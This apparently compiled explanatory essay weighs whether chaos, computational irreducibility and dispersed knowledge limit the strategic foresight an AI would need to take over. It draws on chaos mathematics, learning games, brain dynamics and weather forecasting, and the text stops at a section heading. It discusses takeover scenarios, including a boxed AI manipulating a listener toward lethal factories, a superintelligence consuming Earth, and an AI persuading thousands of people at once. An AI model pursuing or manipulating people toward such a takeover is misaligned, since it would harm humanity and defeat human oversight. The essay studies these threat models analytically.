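# Chaos, computational irreducibility and dispersed knowledge as limits on an AI's strategic foresight

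## What is the dispute about?

Strategic foresight is the ability to predict the results of one's actions well enough to choose a plan that works over months or years. The dispute over how much foresight an AI could have is part of a wider argument about AI takeover, meaning an AI system gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Some critics of takeover scenarios argue that no mind, however intelligent, can see far enough ahead to carry out a takeover. Defenders mostly accept that foresight has limits but deny that these limits give humans much protection.

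People who work on AI safety tell a story that is an extreme example of the kind of plan in dispute. An AI sits in a "box", a computer with no link to the outside world, and talks to one person. It says something that leads this person to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they see. This sets off a sequence of events that no human could understand, ending with microscopic factories that have the power to kill everyone. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson retell the story in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and call it ridiculous. They admit that they never found it in writing and that many people's worries about AI do not depend on it. The story is still relevant because the AI's plan depends entirely on predicting the effects of what it says.

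The AI would have to predict how the first listener's brain will respond to a sentence, closely enough to get a particular tone of voice out of that person some time later. It would then have to predict how a stranger it has never observed will hear that tone, and what the stranger will do differently as a result. It would also have to predict the behaviour of everyone the stranger deals with, along with the traffic, illness and weather that determine who meets whom. If the plan depended on thirty such steps all going as predicted, and the AI could predict each one correctly 90 per cent of the time, the plan would succeed about 4 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 30).

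Ninety per cent is probably too high for the first link. AI Impacts argues that where brain activity is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. Much human behaviour is still predictable, because some brain processes are not chaotic and others have steady averages, but averages are little help to a plan that depends on one person's exact tone. The boxed AI also gets only one move, whereas a planner that can watch events and correct its course needs much less prediction.

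### The takeover scenario and the proposed limits

Serious accounts of takeover require less than this. The best known is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that developers cannot choose what AI systems will end up wanting, because they grow these systems through an automatic training process that nobody fully understands. In their scenario, one such system becomes a superintelligence, far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. It gains power over the physical world, for instance by designing organisms that serve it as factories, and humans cannot stop it. In an online supplement to the book, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that the AI would most likely consume the Earth for resources and wipe out humanity in the process.

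Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a less detailed version in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He imagines a "country" of 50 million AI geniuses in a data centre, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to take ten mental steps in the time a human takes one. If it chose to, this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", by military means or through influence and control. Amodei does not think it would inevitably choose to. Lawfare's review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book lists whether a hostile AI would succeed as one of three questions the book leaves unsettled.

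Nothing in these accounts depends on a tone of voice. They do assume an AI that can carry through long campaigns in a complicated world against people who resist, and sceptics point to three limits on any such planner:

- Chaos: in some systems that follow fixed rules, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so small errors of measurement eventually ruin the forecast.
- Computational irreducibility: for some processes, nobody can find the outcome with substantially less work than running the process step by step.
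- Dispersed knowledge: much of what a planner needs to know is spread over many people, none of whom holds the whole and some of whom could not put their part into words.

These arguments are older than today's AI systems. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016), who argued that the complexity of the environment limits predictability and therefore intelligence.

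### Lee's argument from complex systems

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the sceptical case in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his 2025 Understanding AI review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book. He rejects the book's inference from superhuman intelligence to overwhelming power. However, he accepts its argument that developers cannot reliably make an AI want what they want, and he thinks people who dismiss superhuman AI as too distant to matter are complacent.

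Lee begins with the book's treatment of evolution. Peacocks have long, colourful tails, which make it harder to escape predators, because early peahens happened to develop a taste for large tails. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if evolution ran again in very similar circumstances, the result would be wildly different, and "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are." Lee agrees, and asks how they can then expect a superintelligence to figure out how DNA works in about a week and go on to design living things to order. He thinks organisms, wars, elections and cultures are too complex for anyone ever to understand or control fully. Beyond some point, the only way to find out whether an idea works is to try it. Trials are slow and often go wrong, so they limit the pace of progress even when the experimenter is brilliant.

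The tension he found is real, but the argument overlooks the difference between predicting what evolution would produce and engineering an organism. An engineer can choose designs whose behaviour is comparatively easy to foresee. A large advantage is also possible even when experiments are slow. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei grants almost everything Lee says about slow experiments: cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, one experiment often has to wait for the result of another, and studies on humans can take years. He still guesses that having many more talented researchers could speed up biology's most important discoveries at least tenfold. One reason he gives is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it is based on, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general,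 and much of that delay was because nobody had thought of the idea.

Lee also criticizes the comparison with chess, which Yudkowsky and Soares use repeatedly. Chess players see the whole board, the rules are simple enough for a program to search many moves ahead, and the two sides start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. Generals, whereas they also plan against an opponent, have to act on partial information in a situation that seldom develops as they expected. An AI attempting a takeover would also start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Lee notes that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but power stayed with Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman, who commanded the factories and armies needed to use the scientists' ideas. This argument is about resources and would hold even in a perfectly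 predictable world. It is also a weaker guide to takeover than it seems, because these scientists were not trying to overthrow the governments they worked for.

A human can avoid humiliation at chess, Lee adds, by running a copy of the same program and playing its moves, which gives roughly even odds. Similarly, humans could take advice from the second-best AI, and Lee thinks the best AI is unlikely to become dramatically smarter than humans who do so. He expects the first superhuman system to be only slightly ahead of the smartest humans, with rival laboratories a few months behind. *Foom & Doom 1* contains the opposite forecast, that a future type of AI might need as little as 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent. One system could then be far ahead before anyone had a rival to consult.

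Lee is among the writers who accept that AI is progressing rapidly but doubt the most dramatic accounts of where it leads. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but were nothing like a separate species. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, shares much of this scepticism but finds none of the arguments for it decisive. He thinks they show, at most, that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale.

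### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments from unpredictability often conflate three claims: that foresight has a limit, that humans are already near it, and that an AI therefore could not take over. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the other two.

For some systems, physics can show whether there is a limit to foresight. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) imagine a superintelligence with any amount of memory and computing power, constrained only by the laws of nature, so any limit on it also applies to every lesser mind. Chaos limits what it can predict, because some atomic-scale uncertainty is impossible to remove and chaos can amplify it until the forecast is useless. Amodei accepts this too. The proof does not extend easily to a war or an economy, though, and Heninger and Johnson say that claims about such messy systems are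 harder to establish.

To show that humans are near the ceiling, one has to compare human performance with the best possible performance on each task. AI Impacts illustrates this with three games. Children learn to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so nobody can do much better than an ordinary adult. In chess, the best machine has beaten the best human since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot through more than a few bounces because the ball's motion is chaotic, and a superintelligence would face the same low ceiling on prediction. It could still play better than a human by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. Heninger and Johnson call the gap between human and best possible ability "headroom". Knowing that a ceiling exists is not enough to tell how large the headroom is. In chess, for example, the ceiling is perfect play, and humans are far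 below it.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* objected that the post merged these two claims. The commenter's counterexample was an AI that could do whatever ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do working together at a hundred times human speed. Such an AI would be far more capable than present-day humanity without being omniscient.

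The conclusion about takeover needs yet another kind of evidence, about how much foresight a takeover requires and what the AI's opponents can do. If an AI could win through speed, numbers or possession of vital machinery, a few weeks of foresight might be enough, and the conclusion would fail even if humans were at the ceiling. Conversely, humans could be far below the ceiling and still be safe if they had equally good AI systems on their side. Not everyone who accepts the ceiling draws the conclusion about takeover, which counts against inferring it quickly. Amodei grants the limits that chaos sets and still gives his "country of geniuses" a fairly good shot at taking over. AI Impacts considers Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's view that humans with narrower AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, and finds it unlikely.

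How far ahead any mind can predict is therefore a separate question from how much better an AI could predict than humans who have AI systems of their own.

### How to tell whether a forecaster is near the ceiling

Answering the first question requires separating two kinds of uncertainty. Reducible uncertainty is the part that better data or reasoning would remove. If a dealer lays a card face down, a player can give it only a 1 in 52 chance of being the ace of spades, but would know the card after looking at it. Irreducible uncertainty would remain for any forecaster in the same position. The standard example is whether a particular radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, which no measurement of the atom beforehand can reveal. Most practical questions involve both kinds. The outcome of an election a year away, for example, depends partly on opinions that a better survey would reveal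 today and partly on events that have not happened yet.

The prediction horizon is the time after which a forecast is no better than a simple baseline such as the historical average. For example, someone can forecast the noon temperature in Paris on 20 June by simulating the atmosphere or by averaging the noon temperatures on that date in past years. Heninger and Johnson put the horizon at about ten days, and the average does better for forecasts made further ahead than that. The horizon depends on the question as well as on the system, since anyone can say in January that July in Paris will be warmer. A horizon that forecasters measure today shows only how far present methods reach. To show that nobody will ever forecast further ahead, one needs an argument that the remaining uncertainty is irreducible.

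The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and confident errors raise the score most. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25. Williams describes a 2022 tournament in which a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025, so the forecast on that question scores about 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. A single question is weak evidence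 of a forecaster's skill, which is why the Brier score is an average.

Even a long record of forecasts does not show how close the forecasters are to the best possible score. Suppose each event in a set has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and no further information could improve on that figure. The ideal forecaster says 70 per cent every time and has a long-run average Brier score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). On easier questions, 0.21 would be a poor score. So a human average of 0.21 could mean that humans have reached the limit or that they could still improve a great deal, and distinguishing these cases requires an estimate of the irreducible error.

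### The main replies

Defenders of takeover scenarios make five replies to the argument from unpredictability.

- It proves too much, according to *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, because the same reasoning would show that humans cannot plan either.
- The world may hold many regularities that humans have not yet found and a better mind could use, which is also a point in *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*.
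- Control can take the place of prediction, since a planner can sometimes force an unpredictable system into a predictable state.
- A competent planner would choose plans that do not rely on predicting the unpredictable, as a commenter argued in the LessWrong discussion.
- An AI with imperfect foresight "just needs to be a lot better than us", as one of Lee's readers wrote on Understanding AI.

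## How does chaos limit prediction?

Chaos has the simplest mathematics of the three proposed limits on foresight. One short formula gives how long a forecast of a chaotic system stays useful and shows how little a better forecaster can extend that time.

### How fast errors grow

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simple rule to show how a system with no randomness can become unpredictable. The rule starts with a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below one half, the rule doubles it. If it is above one half, the rule doubles it and subtracts the result from 2. The same rule is then applied to each new number. Starting from 0.2, it produces 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on forever. Starting from 0.201, it produces 0.402, 0.804, 0.392 and 0.784, so the two sequences look alike at first. But each step doubles the gap between them. The gap is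 0.128 after seven steps and 0.512 after nine, which is more than half the whole range. By then, someone who thought the starting number was 0.2 when it was 0.201 can no longer usefully predict where the sequence is.

Errors grow in the same way in other chaotic systems, though at different rates. After a time t, an initial error d has grown on average to

d × exp(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small differences grow. In Lorenz's rule λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step, because every step doubles the gap. Most systems amplify differences more in some states than in others, which is why the definition needs an average. The formula holds only while the error is small, since two states of a system can be only so far apart.

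A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate. Setting d × exp(λT) equal to that tolerance and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance/d)

The horizon grows only logarithmically as the initial error shrinks. In Lorenz's rule, measuring the starting number a thousand times more accurately adds ten steps to the horizon, and a further thousandfold improvement adds only another ten. To double the horizon, a forecaster whose initial error is a thousandth of the tolerance would have to reduce it to a millionth. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. Extra computing power also has logarithmic returns, because rounding errors and small mistakes in the equations grow just as measurement errors do. λ is a property of the system, so it is the same for every forecaster who only watches, however clever.

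### The pinball calculation

Heninger (2023) analyzed a simplified pinball table on which a ball bounces without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm. Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles, which differ by at least d/R. Bouncing doubles that difference, so the balls leave on paths that diverge at an angle of at least 2d/R. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5 for this table.

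An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows by a factor of 5¹² in twelve bounces, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the forecaster would lose track of the ball within four bounces. Improving the accuracy a millionfold, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine bounces to the forecast (ln 1,000,000 divided by ln 5 is about 8.6).

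Heninger concludes that nobody could ever predict more than twelve bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This limit is probably too strict. The principle restricts heavy objects less than light ones, and for a steel ball of about 80 grams it would allow a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, although heat and surface roughness would limit the precision well before that. But even placing the ball ten million times more precisely would add only ten bounces.

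A commenter on the LessWrong version of Heninger's article, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, objected that the unpredictability of an idealised table with no players proves nothing about a ceiling on skill. This is a fair criticism of any argument that moves too quickly from limits on prediction to limits on performance, and the article itself mentions that professional players mostly avoid the chaos.

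### Lorenz's two arguments about the weather

Lorenz was interested in whether anyone could forecast the weather far ahead. In his 1963 paper he studied a layer of fluid heated from below, in which warm fluid rises, cools and sinks again. He reduced the problem to three equations:

dX/dt = 10(Y − X)
dY/dt = 28X − Y − XZ
dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X stands for the strength of the circulation, Y for the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and Z for how far the change of temperature with height departs from a straight line. When Lorenz ran the equations on a computer from a state almost at rest, the circulation grew, came close to a steady flow and then oscillated around it in slowly growing swings. After about 1,650 steps the flow reversed direction, then kept reversing at irregular intervals. Lorenz noticed that the height of each peak in Z almost exactly determined the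 height of the next. The doubling rule is an idealised version of that relationship.

Lorenz also gave a more general argument about systems that stay within fixed bounds and never settle into a repeating pattern. Because such a system is bounded, it must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would follow its earlier path from then on and so repeat itself. Since it does not repeat itself, small differences must grow. He concluded that, without exact knowledge of the present, prediction of the sufficiently distant future is "impossible by any method".

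The argument does not give the length of the horizon, which Lorenz thought could be a few days or a few centuries. Twelve years later, Lorenz (1975) wrote that the theory guarantees that predictability decays, but that estimates of the rate have to come from elsewhere, at first from simple models. So proof that a system is chaotic is not evidence that its horizon is short. For example, the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but AI Impacts doubts that forecast errors would grow noticeably in less than 100,000 years.

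Under the logarithmic law, a forecaster could in principle predict any distance ahead by measuring accurately enough. In 1969 Lorenz argued that this might not be true of the atmosphere. It contains motions of every size, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres across, and the small ones change faster. An error in the small motions spreads to motions about twice as large, then to motions twice as large again, until it affects the whole weather pattern. Better instruments confine the initial error to smaller motions, but it then spreads from them more quickly.

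*Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, gives a scaling argument for a finite limit on weather prediction. In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence, each time the size of the motions halves, the time an error needs to spread to the next size up falls to about 0.63 of what it was. If the final stage, up to the largest weather systems, takes five days, the stage before it takes 3.1 days, the one before that 2.0 days, and so on. Even with infinitely many stages, the total is only 5/(1 − 0.63), or about 13.5 days. Observing motions down to a thousandth of the size of the largest would allow forecasts to reach 99 per cent of that limit, and perfect observation of everything smaller would add about three hours.

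The total is finite only if enough of the flow's energy is in small motions. If the energy at wavenumber k (the number of waves per unit of distance) falls off as k to the power −p, p must be less than 3, and in three-dimensional turbulence it is 5/3. Lorenz's model gave a prediction horizon of about an hour for motions the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest.

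Meteorologists widely accept this conclusion but are less comfortable with the model. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for the 5/3 spectrum. The choice matters because models of turbulence suggest an absolute limit in three dimensions but none in two (Snyder, 2004, *On the predictability of flows with many scales*), and the atmosphere's largest motions are close to two-dimensional. Durran and Gingrich (2014) raised a different doubt. In simulations of two winter storms, the initial errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths, which suggests that large-scale errors often spoil regional forecasts before very small disturbances have time to affect them. Better observations could remove some of those large-scale errors. The logarithmic law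 is therefore secure, but the absolute limit for the atmosphere is still a well-supported hypothesis.

### What stays predictable

Chaos can prevent us from predicting a system's exact state far ahead while still letting us predict its long-run statistics. Someone who knows the starting number in Lorenz's doubling rule to only a few decimal places cannot predict the value after a few dozen steps. Yet for almost every starting number, the values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their long-run average is one half and about a tenth of them fall between 0.3 and 0.4. Lorenz similarly observed that turbulence is often regular in its statistics even though it is irregular in its details.

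Scientists can forecast climate despite chaos because the range of likely weather in a place depends on the season, the temperature of the oceans and the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. These change slowly or for reasons that scientists understand. Conserved quantities also remain predictable. The total energy of an isolated system, for instance, stays the same however chaotic its motion becomes. A forecaster can often use such facts for coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few averaged quantities instead of all its details. For example, an engineer can predict the pressure in a gas cylinder without tracking individual molecules.

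Even averages can be hard to predict. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of some chaotic systems drift unpredictably, and that other systems can settle into several quite different kinds of behaviour depending on how they start. They think a superintelligence might find patterns in such systems that humans have missed, but could not recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

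### Are human affairs chaotic?

Proving that a society is chaotic in the technical sense would require knowing the rules it follows, and nobody knows them well enough. Researchers have instead studied simulated games, where they can write the rules themselves.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two players of rock–paper–scissors who gradually shift towards moves that have been doing better than average. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both choose each move at random a third of the time. The simulated players never settled there. When ties were worth nothing, their strategies moved in regular loops. When each tie gave one player a quarter of a win at the other's expense, some starting strategies led to chaos. In the fastest case reported, a small difference doubled about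 every 14 units of the model's time. Other nearby starting strategies still led to regular motion. Even so, each player's average winnings were exactly what the equilibrium would have given.

Outsiders can also learn a lot about such a game. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) estimated the rules of this chaotic game from limited data, and the estimated rules reproduced its overall pattern almost perfectly.

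These results bear on how much an AI could gain by forecasting a rival. Sato and colleagues note that a player who can extrapolate even crudely can exploit an opponent who learns in a regular way. They conjecture that two sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos, and that neither can gain by forecasting the other in either case. If they are right, superior foresight helps most against naive opponents. But the conjecture is unproven, and it concerns a game in which the players start with equal resources.

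Larger games are harder to predict. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) gave two players 50 possible moves each, with random payoffs. The players followed a learning rule that economists use to roughly approximate how people learn. Play settled down when both players quickly forgot the past and one player's gain was nearly the other's loss. It was often chaotic when they had long memories and their interests were less opposed. Some of the chaos had so many dimensions (independently varying quantities) that it was effectively indistinguishable from noise. A move could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods and then suddenly become a favourite.

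Forecasting from past data gets harder as the number of dimensions grows, because the forecaster needs earlier moments that resemble the present, and close matches almost never occur when dozens of quantities vary independently. Galla and Farmer therefore conjecture that no learning method could master some games from experience alone. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model and found that the range of conditions under which play reliably settles down shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows.

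These results may not apply directly to politics or war. The payoffs in these games are random, while laws, contracts and habits make much of real life more regular. The players also learn by fixed rules. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017), which found chaos with only two players and two moves, acknowledges that real people would probably change how they learn as the game went on. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, Frey and Goldstone (2013) had groups of people play a game that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. The groups fell into stable cycles, a pattern that is neither equilibrium nor chaos and that an observer could forecast.

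Long-run averages also remain predictable in some of these models. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) studies a large population choosing repeatedly between two options that get worse as more people choose them, like two roads into a city. It proves that when people adapt quickly and the roads differ, traffic becomes chaotic, but the share of drivers on each road, averaged over time, still converges to its equilibrium value. A planner could therefore predict a road's average traffic over a year without being able to predict its traffic on a particular day.

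It is hard to tell from data whether a real society is chaotic, because chaos and noise look much alike in a record of past events. To tell them apart, researchers need a long record of a system whose rules stay the same. Sato and colleagues put the practical limit at about five dimensions, beyond which the amount of data needed becomes enormous. An economy has far more than five, and its rules change. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds that road traffic provides some of the clearest evidence for chaos in groups of people. It finds reports of chaos in financial markets more doubtful, since traders would exploit any pattern until it disappeared. Without a reliable Lyapunov exponent, nobody can calculate a prediction horizon for a war or an election the way Heninger did for pinball, so the evidence has to come from the accuracy of people's past forecasts.

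### Predicting one person

The boxed AI in the story needed to predict a single listener, and there is better evidence for chaos in brains than in societies. *Chaos in Humans*, which draws largely on a 2003 review by Korn and Faure, describes chaos in the brain at several scales. Single neurons can fire steadily, rhythmically or chaotically. When researchers flash a light at a human or salamander eye, the retina responds the same way to every flash at rates up to about nine flashes a second. Above nine, the response repeats only every second flash, above twelve only every fourth, and above fifteen it is chaotic. In rabbits, the neurons that process smells normally fire chaotically but switch to a regular rhythm when the rabbit detects a smell it has learned.

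The evidence for chaos in the brain as a whole is mixed. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary EEG recordings, taken through the scalp, show chaos or noise, although recordings of epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic. The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* describes one explanation for finding both order and chaos, the critical-brain hypothesis. On this view, the brain works best near the border between the two, because too much order resembles a seizure and too much disorder resembles sedation. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) reports two neuroscientists' suggestion that chaos helps the brain estimate probabilities.

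Where neurons do behave chaotically, errors grow fast. Uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds in connected neurons from guinea pigs and every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in human seizures. AI Impacts bases its one-second limit for copies of a chaotic brain on these rates. Under the logarithmic law, the exact time also depends on how accurate the copy is. An error of one part in a million needs about 20 doublings to become total, which takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the guinea-pig rate and 6 to 10 seconds at the seizure rate, both far too short to help someone plan months ahead.

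Heninger and Johnson qualify this claim heavily. They call the strong version, that human behaviour as a whole is unpredictable, "clearly false". They also admit they cannot show an unbroken chain of chaos from atoms to behaviour. If errors average out at some scale between the two, as they do in a computer chip, a copy accurate at that scale could keep working for much longer. People also predict one another fairly well by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because their brains are alike. Heninger suspects that such rules of thumb may do better than a neuron-by-neuron simulation after the first second, just as climate averages eventually predict better than weather models.

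AI Impacts concludes that if nobody can simulate a particular person, an AI cannot manipulate them by testing thousands of messages on a copy of them and sending the one that works. But a persuader only needs to know which message succeeds more often, and chaos frequently leaves that kind of statistical prediction intact. An AI that writes to ten thousand people and needs a tenth of them to agree is much less exposed to chaos than a confined AI that must persuade one particular person.

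## What have computing power and data bought in weather forecasting?

Weather forecasters issued the first real-time computer forecasts in 1954, and today they compare every forecast with the weather that follows. Their record shows how much better people have become at predicting one chaotic system by spending more on computers, instruments and research. It also gives some idea of how much further they could improve.

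### How a numerical forecast is made

A forecast starts with measurements, about ten million a day according to Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*. Most come from satellites, and the rest come from weather stations, balloons, ships and aircraft. The measurements leave gaps, for example in the winds over the tropics. Forecasters fill these with their previous forecast, which gives a complete but slightly wrong picture of the present atmosphere. They then adjust this picture toward the new measurements, giving more weight to whichever source usually has smaller errors. This is called data assimilation. In its most advanced form, a computer searches for the starting state that would best reproduce all the measurements taken over about 12 hours.

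The computer then divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of motion, the conservation of mass and energy, and the relation between pressure, temperature and density to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes. The result becomes the starting point for the next step. In 2015 the main model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had boxes 16 km wide and took 1,440 ten-minute steps to forecast ten days. A thundercloud can be smaller than a box, so the model uses approximate formulas for the average effect of such clouds.

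Nobody knows the starting state exactly, so forecasters also run the model many times from slightly different states, all compatible with the measurements. This set of runs is called an ensemble. If 35 of 50 runs produce rain in London on Thursday, the chance of rain is roughly 70 per cent. The ensemble also shows how quickly errors are growing on a particular day. The forecaster can trust the details while the runs stay close together. The forecast reaches its prediction horizon once the runs have spread as widely as the weather usually varies at that time of year.

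### The price of an extra day

Bauer and colleagues report that forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade. The six-day forecast of 2015 was as accurate as the five-day forecast of 2005. They also report that forecasters' computing power has grown about tenfold every five years since the 1980s, so each one-day improvement has come with about a hundred times more computing power.

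Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, used American records to estimate how much forecasts improved as computing power grew. The average error of a three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. Between 1956 and 2017, the computing power that the US weather agency used for forecasting grew nearly a trillionfold. For forecasts three to seven days ahead, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drop in error of about a third of a degree.

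Much of the demand for computing comes from making the boxes smaller. Halving their size in all three dimensions takes about eight times as much computing. ECMWF reduced the width of its boxes from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016, which by this rule takes more than 12,000 times as much computing.

The logarithmic law implies a fixed gain each time effort is multiplied by the same factor, but computing did not produce these gains alone. Thompson and colleagues find that computing power accounts for 73 to 94 per cent of the variation in accuracy. This probably overstates computing's contribution, because satellites, assimilation methods and scientific understanding improved over the same decades. Bauer and colleagues think the contributions are hard to separate, but the Southern Hemisphere provides one clue. Forecasts there used to be clearly worse than in the north, but the gap closed around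 1999, when forecasters learned to make proper use of satellite data. The same computers served both hemispheres, so better data and better ways of using it must have closed the gap.

### Models that learn from past weather

In the past few years, forecasters have begun to use neural networks that contain no equations of motion. Developers train them on about forty years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by data assimilation. Each network learns to take the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predict its state 6 to 24 hours later. To forecast further ahead, they feed each output back in as the next input. According to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), such models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures and need orders of magnitude less computing power to run. They still depend on physics-based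 models, which help produce both their training data and the starting state for each forecast.

ECMWF now runs a learned ensemble in its regular service. The US National Hurricane Center has used learned models since June 2025, and in 2026 it added one from Google DeepMind to some of the blended forecasts its specialists consult. AFP reported in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that this model's three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Штучний інтелект навчився передбачати траєкторію ураганів на добу раніше* (2026), puts the model's average error in a storm's position five days ahead at about 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. It adds that a full 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on a specialised chip.

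At the old rate, extending forecasts by a day would have taken a decade and a hundredfold increase in computing. DeepMind gained that day by changing the method. The time and computing that better forecasts used to require were therefore partly due to one way of forecasting, and a planner with better ideas may need less of both.

Hurricane forecasts also give some evidence of how an AI compares with humans who have AI. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). By September that year, the model had already predicted storm tracks more accurately than the Hurricane Center's official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to Lowry (2026), in *The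 AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. The official forecasters had access to the model and would have been slightly more accurate if they had copied its forecasts.

On storm tracks, human judgment has not recently improved on the best model. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced that model's open release, so anyone can have its forecasts. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, told AFP that specialists matter more than ever, which may be true of forecasting as a whole. His reasons were that individual models can change their forecasts wildly from one run to the next and do not analyze live data from aircraft.

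### Why forty years of data were enough

The success of learned models surprised many researchers. Lorenz had doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past data alone, and a later estimate was that it would take 10³⁰ years of data. Both judgments assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day closely resembling today and see what followed. Close matches are too rare for that method to work, as they are in Galla and Farmer's complicated games.

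Neural networks avoided this problem by using forty years of data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest several reasons why this worked. A network learns a smooth rule for how weather changes and does not need a close match. It can also apply what it learns from storms in one region to similar storms elsewhere. The researchers particularly stress coarse-graining. Reanalysis leaves out the smallest and fastest motions, so the network learns their average effect on large weather systems without tracking them. A physics-based model that represents small motions explicitly also reproduces the rapid growth of errors in them.

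They tested this explanation on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, training twelve networks of identical design on versions of the data that differed in completeness. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well. Training on all the data made a network behave more like the real system, including its explosive growth of small errors, but made its forecasts of the slow variables about seven times worse.

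The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, a learned model with four separate networks. The network with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the one with one-hour steps for only 2.0 days. (By convention, a forecast is useful while its departures from the seasonal average correlate at 0.6 or better with the real ones.) The one-hour network also takes 24 times as many steps and can add some error at each, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the drop.

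Weather forecasting is a reason to be cautious about the argument that human affairs have too many interacting parts for a machine to learn. The same argument about the weather was wrong by a factor of more than 10²⁸, though it was respectable at the time. It failed because forecasters mostly want to know about large weather systems, which follow learnable rules of their own. It is unknown whether politics or war has similar rules at a coarse level.

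### How far away is the limit?

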